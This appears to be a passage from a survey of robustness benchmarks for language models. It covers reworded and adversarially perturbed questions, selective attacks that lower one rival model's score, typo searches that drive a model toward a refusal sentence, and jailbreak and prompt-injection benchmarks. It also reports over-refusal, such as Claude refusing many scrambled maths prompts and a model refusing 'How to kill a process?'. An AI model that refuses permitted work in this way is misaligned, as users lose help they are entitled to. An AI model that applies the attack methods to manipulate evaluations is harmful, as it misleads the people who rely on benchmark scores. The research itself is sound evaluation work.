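| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These scores are the worst in each category, and the worst of several scores will usually be below the clean one even if the differences are due to chance. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which Romanou and colleagues acknowledge puts it at a disadvantage. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only cut its average loss under the most harmful word edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

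A single kind of edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. A change can be as small as one swap between neighbouring models, but leaderboards often rank models by such small differences.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the grammar but kept the words, for instance by turning active sentences into passive ones. They used MMLU, 1,000 SQuAD questions, and AMEGA, which has 135 open-ended clinical questions. In AMEGA, a language model marks the answers against 1,337 criteria, for up to 50 points per case.

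Replacing words with synonyms lowered the models' MMLU scores by an average of 7.7 points, while changing the grammar lowered them by 1.6. The gap was smaller on SQuAD (3.4 versus 2.7 F1 points) and AMEGA (1.3 versus 0.5 points out of 50). A large drop can leave the models' rankings unchanged if they all lose about the same number of points. The rankings barely changed on MMLU, where scores fell most, but were less stable on SQuAD and AMEGA.

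Some of the damage on MMLU may come from the synonyms themselves. One question asks which of four approaches expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". A psychology student would probably still find it, but the question now also tests whether the student can recognise a renamed theory. The team told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but it replaced this one.

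### Attacks aimed at one model

Rewording can also favour one model over another. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, looked for edits to the instructions and questions of MMLU that lower one model's score without changing the others' scores. They used 285 questions and three open models of similar size. Their attacks had access to the probability that the target model gave to each answer.

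An ordinary word-replacement attack on Qwen2-7B cut its accuracy from 74% to 52%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69% to 60% on the same altered questions, so Qwen dropped from first to second. The team then required each edit to fool the target model while the other two models still answered correctly. Under this rule, an attack on Mistral-7B cut its accuracy from 59% to 46%, while Qwen stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%.

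The other two models' scores were stable partly because the rule selects for stability. A fourth model that the search never used would be a better test. Several of the largest reported drops are also invalid, because they come from comparing a score on chemistry questions alone with a clean score on all 285 questions. Still, the Mistral result shows that someone who controls a benchmark's wording could lower a rival's score with edits that look harmless. Raising a chosen model's score was harder. Trained paraphrases raised a Qwen model's score by five points but lowered Llama's by 16.

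### Does robustness come with capability?

If better models were automatically more robust, there would be less need for these benchmarks. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness follows once a model masters a task, and recommend putting less effort into measuring it separately. The other studies mostly find that larger models remain fragile. They don't test the same thing or use the same tasks:

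| Study | What it alters | Tasks | Reported link with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Instruction | Nine fixed-answer sets, reading, translation, mathematics | No clear link with size |
| Romanou and colleagues | Question and layout | Six multiple-choice sets, mathematics, code | Large models remain sensitive |
| Kostić and colleagues | Question text | MMLU, SQuAD, clinical questions | Effect of size depends on the task |
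| Dubrovsky and colleagues | Instruction and question | MMLU | Larger models can lose more |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Wording, examples, noise, randomness | Six fixed-answer sets, plus published results on tables | Robustness rises with task performance |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, from film reviews to GPQA. They ran every item in 24 versions, and counted a model as robust on an item only if all 24 answers were the same. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. The models were 95% to 97% accurate on film reviews and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of them. Consistency was lowest on GPQA, which is much harder.

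Some of this link between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic, since a model that is almost always right must usually give the same answer. The team therefore compared its results with a baseline in which errors are independent. Under that baseline, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer all 24 versions correctly only 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). The real models did much better. But errors are never independent, because some reviews are harder than others, and a model that always fails on the same 3% will be perfectly consistent. Beating the baseline therefore shows that errors cluster on certain items, which is a weaker finding than robustness.

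The same paper includes exceptions. Two versions of the open model gpt-oss had nearly equal accuracy on a set of yes/no questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. Among the published results on tables, the model with the lowest performance on a set of financial questions (0.04) had the highest robustness of all 14 models (0.63). The robustness measure gives the maximum score to a model whose performance doesn't change, even if it is always zero.

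The results of Kostić and colleagues seem to contradict the claim most directly, but they are weak evidence that size makes models more fragile. On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more points to synonyms (a correlation of 0.84), but the smallest models scored too low to lose many. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing among four options would give, and lost 0.9 points. The drop rate, which divides the loss by the original score, was lower for Qwen3-235B (9.4 points from 85.5, or 0.11) than for Qwen3-4B (9.7 points from 66.0, or 0.15). On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models also lost fewer points.

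Dubrovsky and colleagues' comparison of small and large models from the same family is even weaker, because they always aimed the attack at the largest model.

The *Brittlebench* results suggest that larger models handle some edits better, but not others. With padding, Llama 3.1 lost 21.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 10.5 at 70 billion. With changes to words, all eight models in the study lost between 6.5 and 9.4 points, and GPT-5, which lost 9.3, did almost as badly as the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

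Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score also measures the share of variance caused by wording, which can rise while the amount falls. At 50% accuracy the total variance is 0.25, and at 95% it is 0.0475. If wording causes a quarter of the variance at 50% accuracy and half at 95%, the more accurate model has the higher brittleness score, but its answers vary less with wording (0.024 against 0.063). High brittleness on MMLU is therefore compatible with the claim that models become more stable on tasks they master. This doesn't explain the result on GPQA, where wording also caused over half of the variance, because the open models in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' tests averaged only 45% there, far from mastery. Guessing may be the better explanation, since a model that doesn't know the answer can easily guess differently when the wording changes.

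On balance, the studies support a narrower version of the claim. Models tend to be more consistent on tasks they do well, but size alone is a poor guide to consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that they tested only light edits and no closed models, and that strong adversarial attacks may behave differently. Even on film reviews, their best case, between 6% and 19% of the items received a different answer in at least one of the 24 versions, and an attacker who can try all 24 needs only one that works.

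## Which tasks the existing benchmarks and surveys cover

Most of the tests described so far require an answer that a program can mark, such as a label, a letter or a number. The table below compares 18 robustness benchmarks to show how typical this is. Each is a reusable test that deliberately changes a language model's input or consists of items people wrote to make models fail. The table excludes tests that use unaltered text (out-of-distribution sets and most hallucination tests), single attack methods, and platforms such as aiXamine that reuse other benchmarks' items. It includes SCORE, which rewords instructions without searching for harmful wordings, because an attacker could use the same rewordings.

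One of the newest benchmarks, *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests decision models, which return a choice, a true-or-false judgement or a rating instead of free text. Developers use these models for jobs such as filtering content and routing customer requests.

The details of AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++, PromptRobust, Brittlebench and DecisionRobust come from the papers that introduced them. Details of most of the other benchmarks come from surveys. Kumar and Mishra describe R2ATA, SCORE, FLEX and the two logic sets, and Zhang and colleagues describe ReCode and RobuT. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the harmful-request benchmarks, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) gives the sizes of the two injection benchmarks.

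A survey's description of a benchmark can be wrong. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ANLI as sentences with spelling errors and synonyms, but ANLI's annotators wrote new claims to mislead a model. A dash in the last column means the survey mentions no human check.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Answer | Altered part | Score | Human check |
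|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD, 2017 | Reading comprehension | Short text | Passage, by an added sentence | Match with the right answer | Yes |
| ANLI, 2020 | Inference | Label | None; people wrote new items | Accuracy | Yes |
| AdvGLUE, 2021 | Sentiment, duplicate questions, inference | Label | Text to label | Accuracy | Vote on about two-thirds |
| ReCode, 2022 | Writing code | Program | Task description, names, code layout | Tests of the program | — |
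| PromptRobust, 2023 | Eight, including reading, translation and mathematics | Label, number or free text | Instruction | Accuracy, F1, BLEU | Sample of 100 |
| AdvGLUE++, 2023 | Same as AdvGLUE | Label | Text to label | Accuracy | None reported |
| RobuT, 2023 | Questions about tables | Short text | Table or question | Match with the right answer | People made the changes |
| ReClor-plus and LogiQA-plus, 2023 | Logical reasoning | Multiple choice | Answer options | Accuracy | — |
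| AdvBench, 2023 | Harmful requests | Free text | Request, by an added string | Attack success rate | — |
| R2ATA, 2024 | Mathematics, reasoning, exam questions | Number or choice | Question, by typos | Accuracy | — |
| HarmBench, 2024 | Harmful requests | Free text | Request, by 18 methods | Attack success rate, mostly from a trained classifier | — |
| JailbreakBench, 2024 | 100 harmful requests | Free text | Request | Attack success rate, from rules or a model | — |
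| InjecAgent, 2024 | Jobs with 17 tools (1,054 cases) | Actions | Material the agent reads | Attack success rate | — |
| AgentDojo, 2024 | 97 jobs (629 injections) | Actions | Material the agent reads | Jobs done, attack success rate | — |
| SCORE, 2025 | Exams, mathematics | Choice or formula | Instruction, order of options | Accuracy range, consistency | — |
| FLEX, 2025 | Questions about social groups | Choice | Prompt, for example by a biased persona | Whether the answer stays unbiased | — |
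| Brittlebench, 2026 | Exams, mathematics, code | Choice, number or program | Question and layout | Accuracy, brittleness | Sample |
| DecisionRobust, 2026 | Filtering, routing, relevance and others | Choice, true or false, rating | Text, image or sensor data; added instructions | Attack success rate | Every text edit in the final set |

None of the 18 has a summarization task. An agent in AgentDojo may have to summarize text as one step of a job, but its score reflects the whole job.

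In 12 of the benchmarks, a program can compare every answer with a correct one or run it against tests. The five security benchmarks collect free text or actions, but they mainly score whether the attack worked. Only PromptRobust scores the quality of a longer piece of writing, in its two translation sets, where it alters the instruction but not the text to be translated.

Adversarial SQuAD, RobuT, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and DecisionRobust alter a document or other material that the model has to work from. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ do too, if the short passages in their inference tasks count as documents. All seven score the model on a label, a short answer, a decision or an action, so they don't measure how an altered source affects a longer text that the model writes from it.

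Good results on the tasks in the table also don't guarantee good results on other tasks. Lan and colleagues tested 30 decision models on altered texts and on injected instructions. The small model GLiNER2.5-Decide had the lowest failure rate on altered texts, at 11.4%, but gave the attacker's chosen answer on 55.3% of the injections.

The list depends heavily on surveys and on how they search for and sort benchmarks, so it would miss a summarization test that the surveys overlook.

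### Where the surveys put summarization

Cui and colleagues sort 24 benchmarks under robustness, truthfulness, ethics and bias. Three appear under more than one heading, but none appears under both robustness and truthfulness. A test that changes a few words in a news article and checks whether a model's summary then contains an invented figure would belong under both, because it measures how the edit affects the summary's truthfulness.

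Other surveys also separate summarization from robustness. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a targeted review, not presented as exhaustive. It discusses summarization under performance, with the news collections CNN/Daily Mail, XSum and Gigaword. Under robustness it lists AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++, PromptRobust, a set of noisy questions and a toolkit for adding noise, but no summarization test.

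Liu, Li and colleagues place overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE under general evaluation, and robustness under safety evaluation. Of the five robustness studies they describe in detail, three test jailbreaks and another is *DecodingTrust*. In the fifth, ASSERT, a model must judge whether someone should take a certain action in a given situation, such as a medical or household one, when the situation is reworded or misleading claims are added. This is also a classification task. They also treat excessive refusal as a robustness problem, as when a model won't answer "How to kill a process?" because of the word "kill". Testing for this comes closer to testing ordinary usefulness, but it doesn't test how well a model writes.

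Kumar and Mishra group benchmarks by the kind of failure they target, such as adversarial attacks, unfamiliar data, inconsistency, unfairness under pressure and hallucination. They also have a group for particular tasks, which contains only reasoning and code. Their table includes summarization data through HaluEval, a set of 35,000 samples drawn partly from CNN/Daily Mail. In HaluEval, the model classifies a text as containing a hallucination or not, rather than writing a summary, and the articles have not been altered to mislead it.

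The same survey does contain a measure that would suit summarization, the hallucination rate increase:

increase = hallucination rate under stress − hallucination rate under normal conditions

Kumar and Mishra suggest altering the inputs of existing datasets, including HaluEval. On HaluEval, this would show whether altered text makes a model worse at recognising hallucinations. Testing whether it makes the model hallucinate more would require having the model write new summaries. For example, if 8 of 100 summaries contain an unsupported claim when the articles are intact, and 14 do when the articles contain distracting sentences, the increase is 6 percentage points.

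### What a keyword search can find

Zhang and colleagues searched mainly ten conferences for papers that combine terms such as "robustness" and "generalization" with "large language models", and used preprints only as a supplement. They then read titles and abstracts and excluded papers that mention robustness only in passing. Their keywords include "reasoning" and "long context" but no generation task such as summarization or translation. The search could easily miss a paper on how noisy articles affect the accuracy of summaries if the paper used the word "faithfulness" instead of "robustness". The list of conferences also omits NeurIPS, the large machine learning conference where AdvGLUE appeared.

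The seven datasets in the survey's main table cover altered instructions, common sense, unanswerable mathematics problems, open questions, multilingual commands, code and tables. The text also mentions a few other applications, including translation and attacks on dialogue systems. The survey places BAMBOO, a benchmark of long texts, under adversarial robustness, but the five BAMBOO tasks it lists do not include summarization. They are question answering, hallucination detection, text ranking, language modelling and code completion. Long input is also not an attack, since nobody has changed the text to cause an error.

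The closest relative of summarization in the survey is MultiSim, a collection of over 1.7 million pairs of complex and simple sentences in 12 languages. Rewriting a sentence in simpler words is a generation task, but the survey lists MultiSim as a test of multilingual ability, and the pairs are not attacks either. (One of the survey's tables has a column headed "summarization", but it contains short descriptions of what each benchmark measures.)

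Zhang and colleagues do emphasise generation, but in a different sense. They point out that language models complete every task by generating text, including tasks that older systems solved by choosing a label. This can hide the difference between a classification task and a generation task, since a model that writes the word "positive" has generated text but its answer is still a label.

Their formal definition of robustness has the same limitation. It adds the model's loss on the original input, its loss on the altered input, and the distance between the two results. The tester can adjust the weights of the second and third terms. If the alteration preserves the meaning and the model's label changes, at least one of the two labels is wrong. For a summary, the distance would also count harmless rewording. The tester could set the distance's weight to zero, but would then need a reliable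 way to score each summary on its own.

Surveys from 2026 don't cover the missing tasks either. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), which covers attacks on text and image models, names AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench as the standard benchmarks for text. All three consist of harmful requests.

Talluri selected nine sources from 2020 to 2026, most of them about image models, that were relevant to evaluation methods and either peer-reviewed or widely adopted. He ranked five research gaps by multiplying three scores from 1 to 5, for safety relevance, breadth of deployment and strength of evidence in the nine sources. None of the five gaps concerns the quality of free text. This method is poorly suited to finding neglected tasks, because a task that the sources don't discuss has no evidence in them and can't rank highly.

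### What HELM measures

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) has core tasks that include summarization, question answering, information retrieval, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and other text classification. One of its seven metrics is robustness, measured as a model's worst result over several versions of an item, with changes such as misspellings, different capitalization and synonyms.

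However, HELM doesn't apply every metric to every task. It has seven metrics and 16 core scenarios, which are the specific test settings for these tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reports covering 87.5% of the possible pairs of metric and scenario, or 98 of 112. Some gaps are reasonable, since there is little point in measuring the toxicity of a one-letter answer. But because of the gaps, HELM could include both summarization and robustness without testing summaries of altered articles. Anyone who cites HELM on the robustness of summarization needs a result for that particular pair.

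A robustness score for summaries would also have the weaknesses of the metric it is based on. HELM scores summaries with ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference, so it can penalise a good synonym, as BLEU can.

HELM-lite, the smaller version of HELM, has no summarization task. Its ten scenarios, compared with 42 in the full suite, cover general knowledge, science, medicine, law, stories, translation and mathematics. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), a study of models trained to cheat on public tests, used HELM-lite partly because it needs less computing power. This is direct evidence that computing requirements affect which benchmarks people run, but it doesn't explain why HELM-lite's designers left out summarization.

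### Why labels dominate

One common explanation is that classification datasets come with ready-made labels, so the designer needs no new answers and can check automatically whether an edit changed the correct one. The best evidence for the second advantage comes from Lan and colleagues, who made 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 items by attacking a decision model called Jev. Two other language models then answered each altered item without seeing the correct answer, and an edit counted as valid only if both got it right.

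Before this check, at least one edit succeeded on 69.7% of the items that Jev had originally answered correctly, compared with 36.6% after it. For AutoTrust, one of five other models given the same edits, the rate fell from 48.8% to 12.5%. The drop was largest on the task of picking the relevant passage for a query, where Jev's failure rate fell from 98.0% to 20.4%.

A fall like that could have happened because the edits changed which passage was relevant, or because they also fooled the two checking models, in which case the check discarded valid attacks. People therefore also reviewed the final set and decided on every text edit in it. The same automatic check wouldn't work for summaries, because they have no single right answer.

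These results show that labels are very useful to a benchmark designer, but not that designers chose their tasks for this reason. Lan and colleagues give another reason, which is that many applications need a structured decision rather than free text. If that demand grows, new benchmarks may concentrate on labels even more.

The influence of inherited attack tools on task coverage is easier to document. DecisionRobust uses TextFooler, SememePSO, SCPN and StressTest, which AdvGLUE used five years earlier, and DeepWordBug, which PromptRobust used. Word-changing programs such as TextFooler are easiest to use when the model gives a probability for every label. Wang and colleagues give the clearest statement that tools determined coverage. They left the grammar task out of AdvGLUE because it had no well-defined automatic attack. That was a classification task, but the same reason applies to any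 task for which nobody has built an attack.

Still, these tools can be used on tasks with free-text answers. Zhu and colleagues applied several of them to reading comprehension and translation. They could have tested summarization the same way, by editing the instruction so that it still asked for a summary and leaving the article unchanged.

An attack program needs a score for every edit it tries. Zhu and colleagues needed about 100 runs for one adversarial instruction. With that many runs, a set of 100 articles would produce 10,000 summaries. Scoring them by hand at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, so the search is practical only with an automatic score. Cui and colleagues report that most metrics for the quality of generated text are unsuitable for detecting hallucinations, and that researchers still also rely on manual evaluation.

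This explanation has some support, but it doesn't account for the difference between summarization and translation. ROUGE takes about as little compute as BLEU, and both have well-known weaknesses. Benchmark designers have also accepted imperfect automatic scores elsewhere. HarmBench and JailbreakBench use classifiers or language models to judge free text, even though, as Kumar and Mishra note, such judges can be inconsistent and an attacker can influence them with particular phrases. However, these judges mainly decide whether the model complied with a harmful request, which is simpler than judging a summary. Judging a summary requires checking every claim against the article and identifying what is missing.

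Kumar and Mishra write that robustness is particularly hard to evaluate for generation compared with classification. They cite only one paper for this, and its title concerns the distributional assumptions of benchmarks. Their claim is plausible but closer to expert opinion than to a measured result.

Theoretical work offers a more concrete example of the difference. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines one robustness measure for classification, R_class, and another for generative models, R_stab. It derives upper bounds on R_class, along with a limit on a model's overall vulnerability V:

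V ≤ 1 − R_class

If R_class is 0.8, for example, the vulnerability is at most 0.2. The bound holds only for a restricted group of attacks, termed localized, and extending the results to R_stab "remains an open problem". The theory is therefore more developed for labels than for free text. But a benchmark doesn't need a proven bound to be useful, so this gap doesn't explain why designers have left out summarization.

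## Question answering, mathematics and code

Robustness testing was easiest to extend beyond classification to question answering, mathematics and code, because a program can mark the answers even though the model writes free text. Correct solutions to a word problem rarely use the same words, but the program only has to compare the final number with the right one. For code, it can run the model's solution on a set of test inputs, called unit tests, and check the output. For questions about a name or a date, it can search the answer for the expected text. Each result is still right or wrong, as it was in adversarial SQuAD in 2017.

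Because arithmetic answers can be calculated, a tester can also change the numbers in a problem so that the correct answer changes, then work out the new one. AdvGLUE, by contrast, had to discard edits that changed the correct label.

### One word problem and its variants

Many of the mathematics benchmarks start from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that need only the four basic operations. Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Plus*, altered each of its 1,319 test problems in eight ways, which gave them 10,552 new ones. In one of the originals, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. Six of the eight changes look like this:

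| Change | Altered problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The same facts in different sentences | $18 |
| Distractor | Janet also feeds two eggs to her parrot, but a neighbour gives her two to replace them | $18 |
| New numbers | 20 eggs, five eaten, six for baking, $3 each | $27 |
| Added step | Janet also uses two eggs for a hair mask | $14 |
| Reversal | Janet earns $18 a day; what does each egg cost? | $2 |
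| Missing fact | The problem no longer gives the number of eggs laid | None; the model should point out the gap |

The other two changes make the numbers longer (16 eggs become 1600) or use decimals and fractions.

Of these eight, only rewording and distractors are meant to preserve the answer, so only they test robustness in the strict sense. The hair mask makes the problem longer, and a model that fails on it may just be worse at longer problems. New numbers are a borderline case because they change the answer but not the method. A lower score on them suggests that the model memorised the original or depends on its surface details.

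Combining reworked problems and problems with added distractions in one drop rate hides the difference between them. *Seirênes* (2026), which describes a way to train models against distractions, reports the two separately. It gives plain accuracy on MATH-Perturb, a set of reworked competition problems, and the drop from the clean score on sets where the added material doesn't change the answer.

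### Results on GSM-Plus

GPT-4 drafted the altered problems, and human annotators corrected 18.85% of them. The drafts passed 97% of the time for rewording but only 30% of the time for reversal. Without the human check, many of the problems would have been invalid.

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.25% on GSM8K to 85.58% on GSM-Plus, a drop rate of 0.08. Llama-2-70B's fell from 56.71% to 40.04%, a drop rate of 0.29. Li and colleagues also paired each original problem with each of its variants. GPT-4 solved both problems in 81.54% of pairs, only the original in about 12%, and only the variant in about 4%. It therefore failed on about 13% of the variants whose originals it had solved, which is higher than its drop rate of 0.08.

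Problems with a missing fact lowered scores the most. Li and colleagues publish each model's average with and without these problems, which implies scores on them alone of about 68% for GPT-4, 47% for GPT-3.5 and less than 1% for Llama-2-70B. In one of them, a table tennis player "scores more points" in the second half of a game, and a specialised mathematics model assumed that he scored twice as many. The same calculation gives the human volunteers 106%, so at least one of the published human averages must be wrong.

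Rewording, by contrast, did little harm. Kostić and colleagues did find losses on MMLU, but here GPT-4 was free to rewrite the problems in natural English instead of swapping in synonyms.

Distractors were harder, and some models that write a short program to calculate the answer were especially sensitive to them. In one problem, Jack has $100 and Sophia gives him a fifth of her $100, so he ends up with $120. The altered version adds that Sophia has just bought a $30 book. One such model subtracted both the book's $30 price and the fraction, as 0.2, from Jack's $100 and got $69.80.

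### GSM-Symbolic and the irrelevant clause

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and a formula for each answer. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Gemma2-9b, for instance, fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. One explanation is that some GSM8K problems had leaked into the models' training data.

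GSM-Symbolic treats the variation in scores across its 50 sets of 100 problems as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9b's best set was more than 12 points above its worst, but sets this small vary by chance. If Gemma had a 79.1% chance of solving each problem, which was its average accuracy, the standard deviation of its scores would be √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100), or about 4.1 points. The actual figure was 2.99. Because the scores vary at all, the model must solve some templates in one version and not in another, but this doesn't show how it reasons.

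The average drop is open to a similar objection. Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that the score on the 100 originals is itself based on a small sample, so the comparison needs a test that allows for chance variation in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions, which they reject.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) also note in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that when a problem's numbers are changed, a model may fail because of the arithmetic rather than the reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues had kept their numbers close to the original range, and found that two of the models added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. This partly answers the objection, at least for addition.

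The stronger result in GSM-Symbolic comes from GSM-NoOp, a version with an added clause in each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

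| Model | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 0.17 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 0.34 |
| Gemma2-27b | 88.3 | 30.0 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 0.78 |

These losses are far too large to be explained by sampling error. The paper's figure of "up to 65%" appears to be the percentage points Phi-3-mini lost from its full GSM8K score (83.7 to 18.0), not a relative drop. Showing models eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and no distracting clause, did not help most of them, though a few weaker models improved a lot.

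Some of the clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about kiwis. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves" and two muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but both o1 models subtracted the donated items. That is wrong on a strict reading, but people usually mention a condition because it matters, so some human readers might do the same. Unlike Li and colleagues, Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

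The finding has been influential anyway. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) starts from it and tries to locate the model components that fail when such a clause appears.

Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that affect the answer to math problems, such as a further discount on a phone bill. With two such clauses added, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9b fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94%. These clauses make the problems harder, so the results measure ability as much as robustness.

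### Typos chosen to do damage

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, changed the spelling of problems without changing their facts. Their program, which needs access to the model's internals, finds the words in a problem that most affect how likely the model is to write the target sentence "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It then tries typos in those words, such as a letter from a neighbouring key, a doubled or missing letter, or an extra space, and keeps the one that makes the target sentence most likely. It repeats the search until it has made the planned number of edits.

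On GSM8K, one adversarially chosen typo cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, four cut it to 27.1% and eight to 19.2%. Four random typos cut it only to 39.2%, a drop of 4.5 points compared with 16.6 for four adversarial ones.

Gan and colleagues tested larger models on questions with typos generated by attacking smaller models, and published the questions as a fixed test set, R2ATA. It covers GSM8K, MMLU and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. With eight edits, ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72% to 58% and GPT-4's from 88% to 81%. These results are too weak to support the team's claim that GPT-4 has human-level comprehension, because the typos were aimed at another model and the GPT-4 figures come from only 100 problems per dataset.

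The typos can also change a question's meaning. The team measured how much the original and altered texts overlap, but did not ask people whether the meaning had survived. One GSM8K problem about beef jerky now asks for the price of a stick of "jer kg", which contains a unit of weight. An MMLU question asks which quality an objective should not have, and a typo turned the option "Time-bound" into "Tie-bound", which now fits the question as well as the intended answer, "Broad".

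### Reasoning models in 2026

The models in these studies are old. Researchers have since extended the method to other languages and harder mathematics. For example, *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) adapts GSM-Plus to Bangla. It also describes Math-RoB, a benchmark that rewrites problems without changing the reasoning process. Every model tested on Math-RoB lost accuracy.

Golikov and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They scrambled each problem in 13 ways and told the model how to unscramble it. Some changes reverse the word order, write the text back and forth across a grid, or interleave the words of two problems. Another puts "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. A short script can recover the original exactly, so nobody has to judge whether the meaning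 was preserved.

The commercial models handled the changes well, except Claude, which refused many of the scrambled prompts. The open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the 13 changes, and up to 100% on some of them.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to weak reasoning. The model has to decode the text before it can start on the problem, and any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong. Refusals also scored nothing, although Claude might have solved the problem if it had tried. People also don't usually write their questions in a snake pattern.

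To remove decoding as a factor, the team gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. The team attributes this to the models' own earlier working, which clutters the text they have to attend to. The commercial models lost less accuracy, but because of the cost the team tested them only on sequences of four problems.

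The commercial models' good results hold for 13 fixed transformations. Nobody searched for the most damaging version of each problem, as Gan and colleagues did with typos.

### Code and the worst of several variants

ReCode, a 2022 benchmark for models that write code, gives the model the beginning of a program to complete. The beginning usually contains a function's name and a description of what the function should do. ReCode adds typos to the description or rewords it, and changes the style of the name, for example from `count_vowels` to `countVowels`. It also changes the layout, for example by replacing spaces with tabs, and can rewrite existing code to do the same thing in a different way. None of this should affect what the finished program does, so the same unit tests still apply.

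Since many of these changes have a random element, ReCode makes several variants of each problem and scores the worst. For a model that writes one program per variant, the score is

worst-case score = average over problems of min( pass₁, pass₂, …, passₛ )

Here s is the number of variants, and pass₁ is 1 if the program written for the first variant passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only if all s programs pass.

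Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems in each of five wordings, for an average of 90%. Its worst-case score is also 90% if it fails on the same ten problems every time, but 50% if it fails on a different ten each time. The average is the same in both cases, but a programmer who uses the second model will find that half of the problems have at least one wording that it gets wrong.

This score is closer than an average to the formal definition of an attack, although five random variants rarely include the worst possible one. The score falls as the number of variants grows, so a score from five variants cannot be compared with one from ten. Randomness in the model also lowers it, even if the wording makes no difference.

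A model that gives the same wrong answer to every variant scores zero on ReCode, but it would count as perfectly robust under the consistency measure of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Comparing answers with each other also suits mathematics better than code, because two programs can look different and do the same thing.

Brittlebench, from 2026, applies similar edits to its coding set, but its brittleness score measures whether wording matters more than the choice of problem, while ReCode's worst-case score measures how many problems a model solves however they are worded.

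Neither benchmark covers everything developers now ask of these systems. Zhang and colleagues describe a coding agent that has to understand differently worded requests, work through long examples of existing code, split a hard task into parts and look up relevant material. ReCode mainly tests how models handle differently worded requests, on single functions.

### Questions about retrieved documents

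Many systems answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search for relevant documents and give them to the model along with the question. The search often also returns irrelevant documents. As *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) notes, Yoran and colleagues found in 2023 that irrelevant passages can mislead a model much as irrelevant sentences in a mathematics problem do.

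RGB, a benchmark that Chen, Lin and colleagues published in 2023, tests how well models answer questions using documents they are given. The questions are in English and Chinese and are based on news reports. In one part, some documents contain the answer and others cover the same subject but don't. In another, none of the documents contains the answer, and the model should decline. In a third, someone has replaced a correct fact in the documents with a false one. The team found that models could handle some documents that lacked the answer but often failed to decline when they should have.

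RGB's instructions give the model a sentence to use when the documents are insufficient, so a program can count correct refusals by searching for that sentence. Models don't always use the exact words, so a second count uses a language model to recognise refusals in other wordings. GSM-Plus similarly includes problems with a missing fact, where the right answer is to point out the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' formal account of robustness on unfamiliar data, a model may return either the right answer or "not known".

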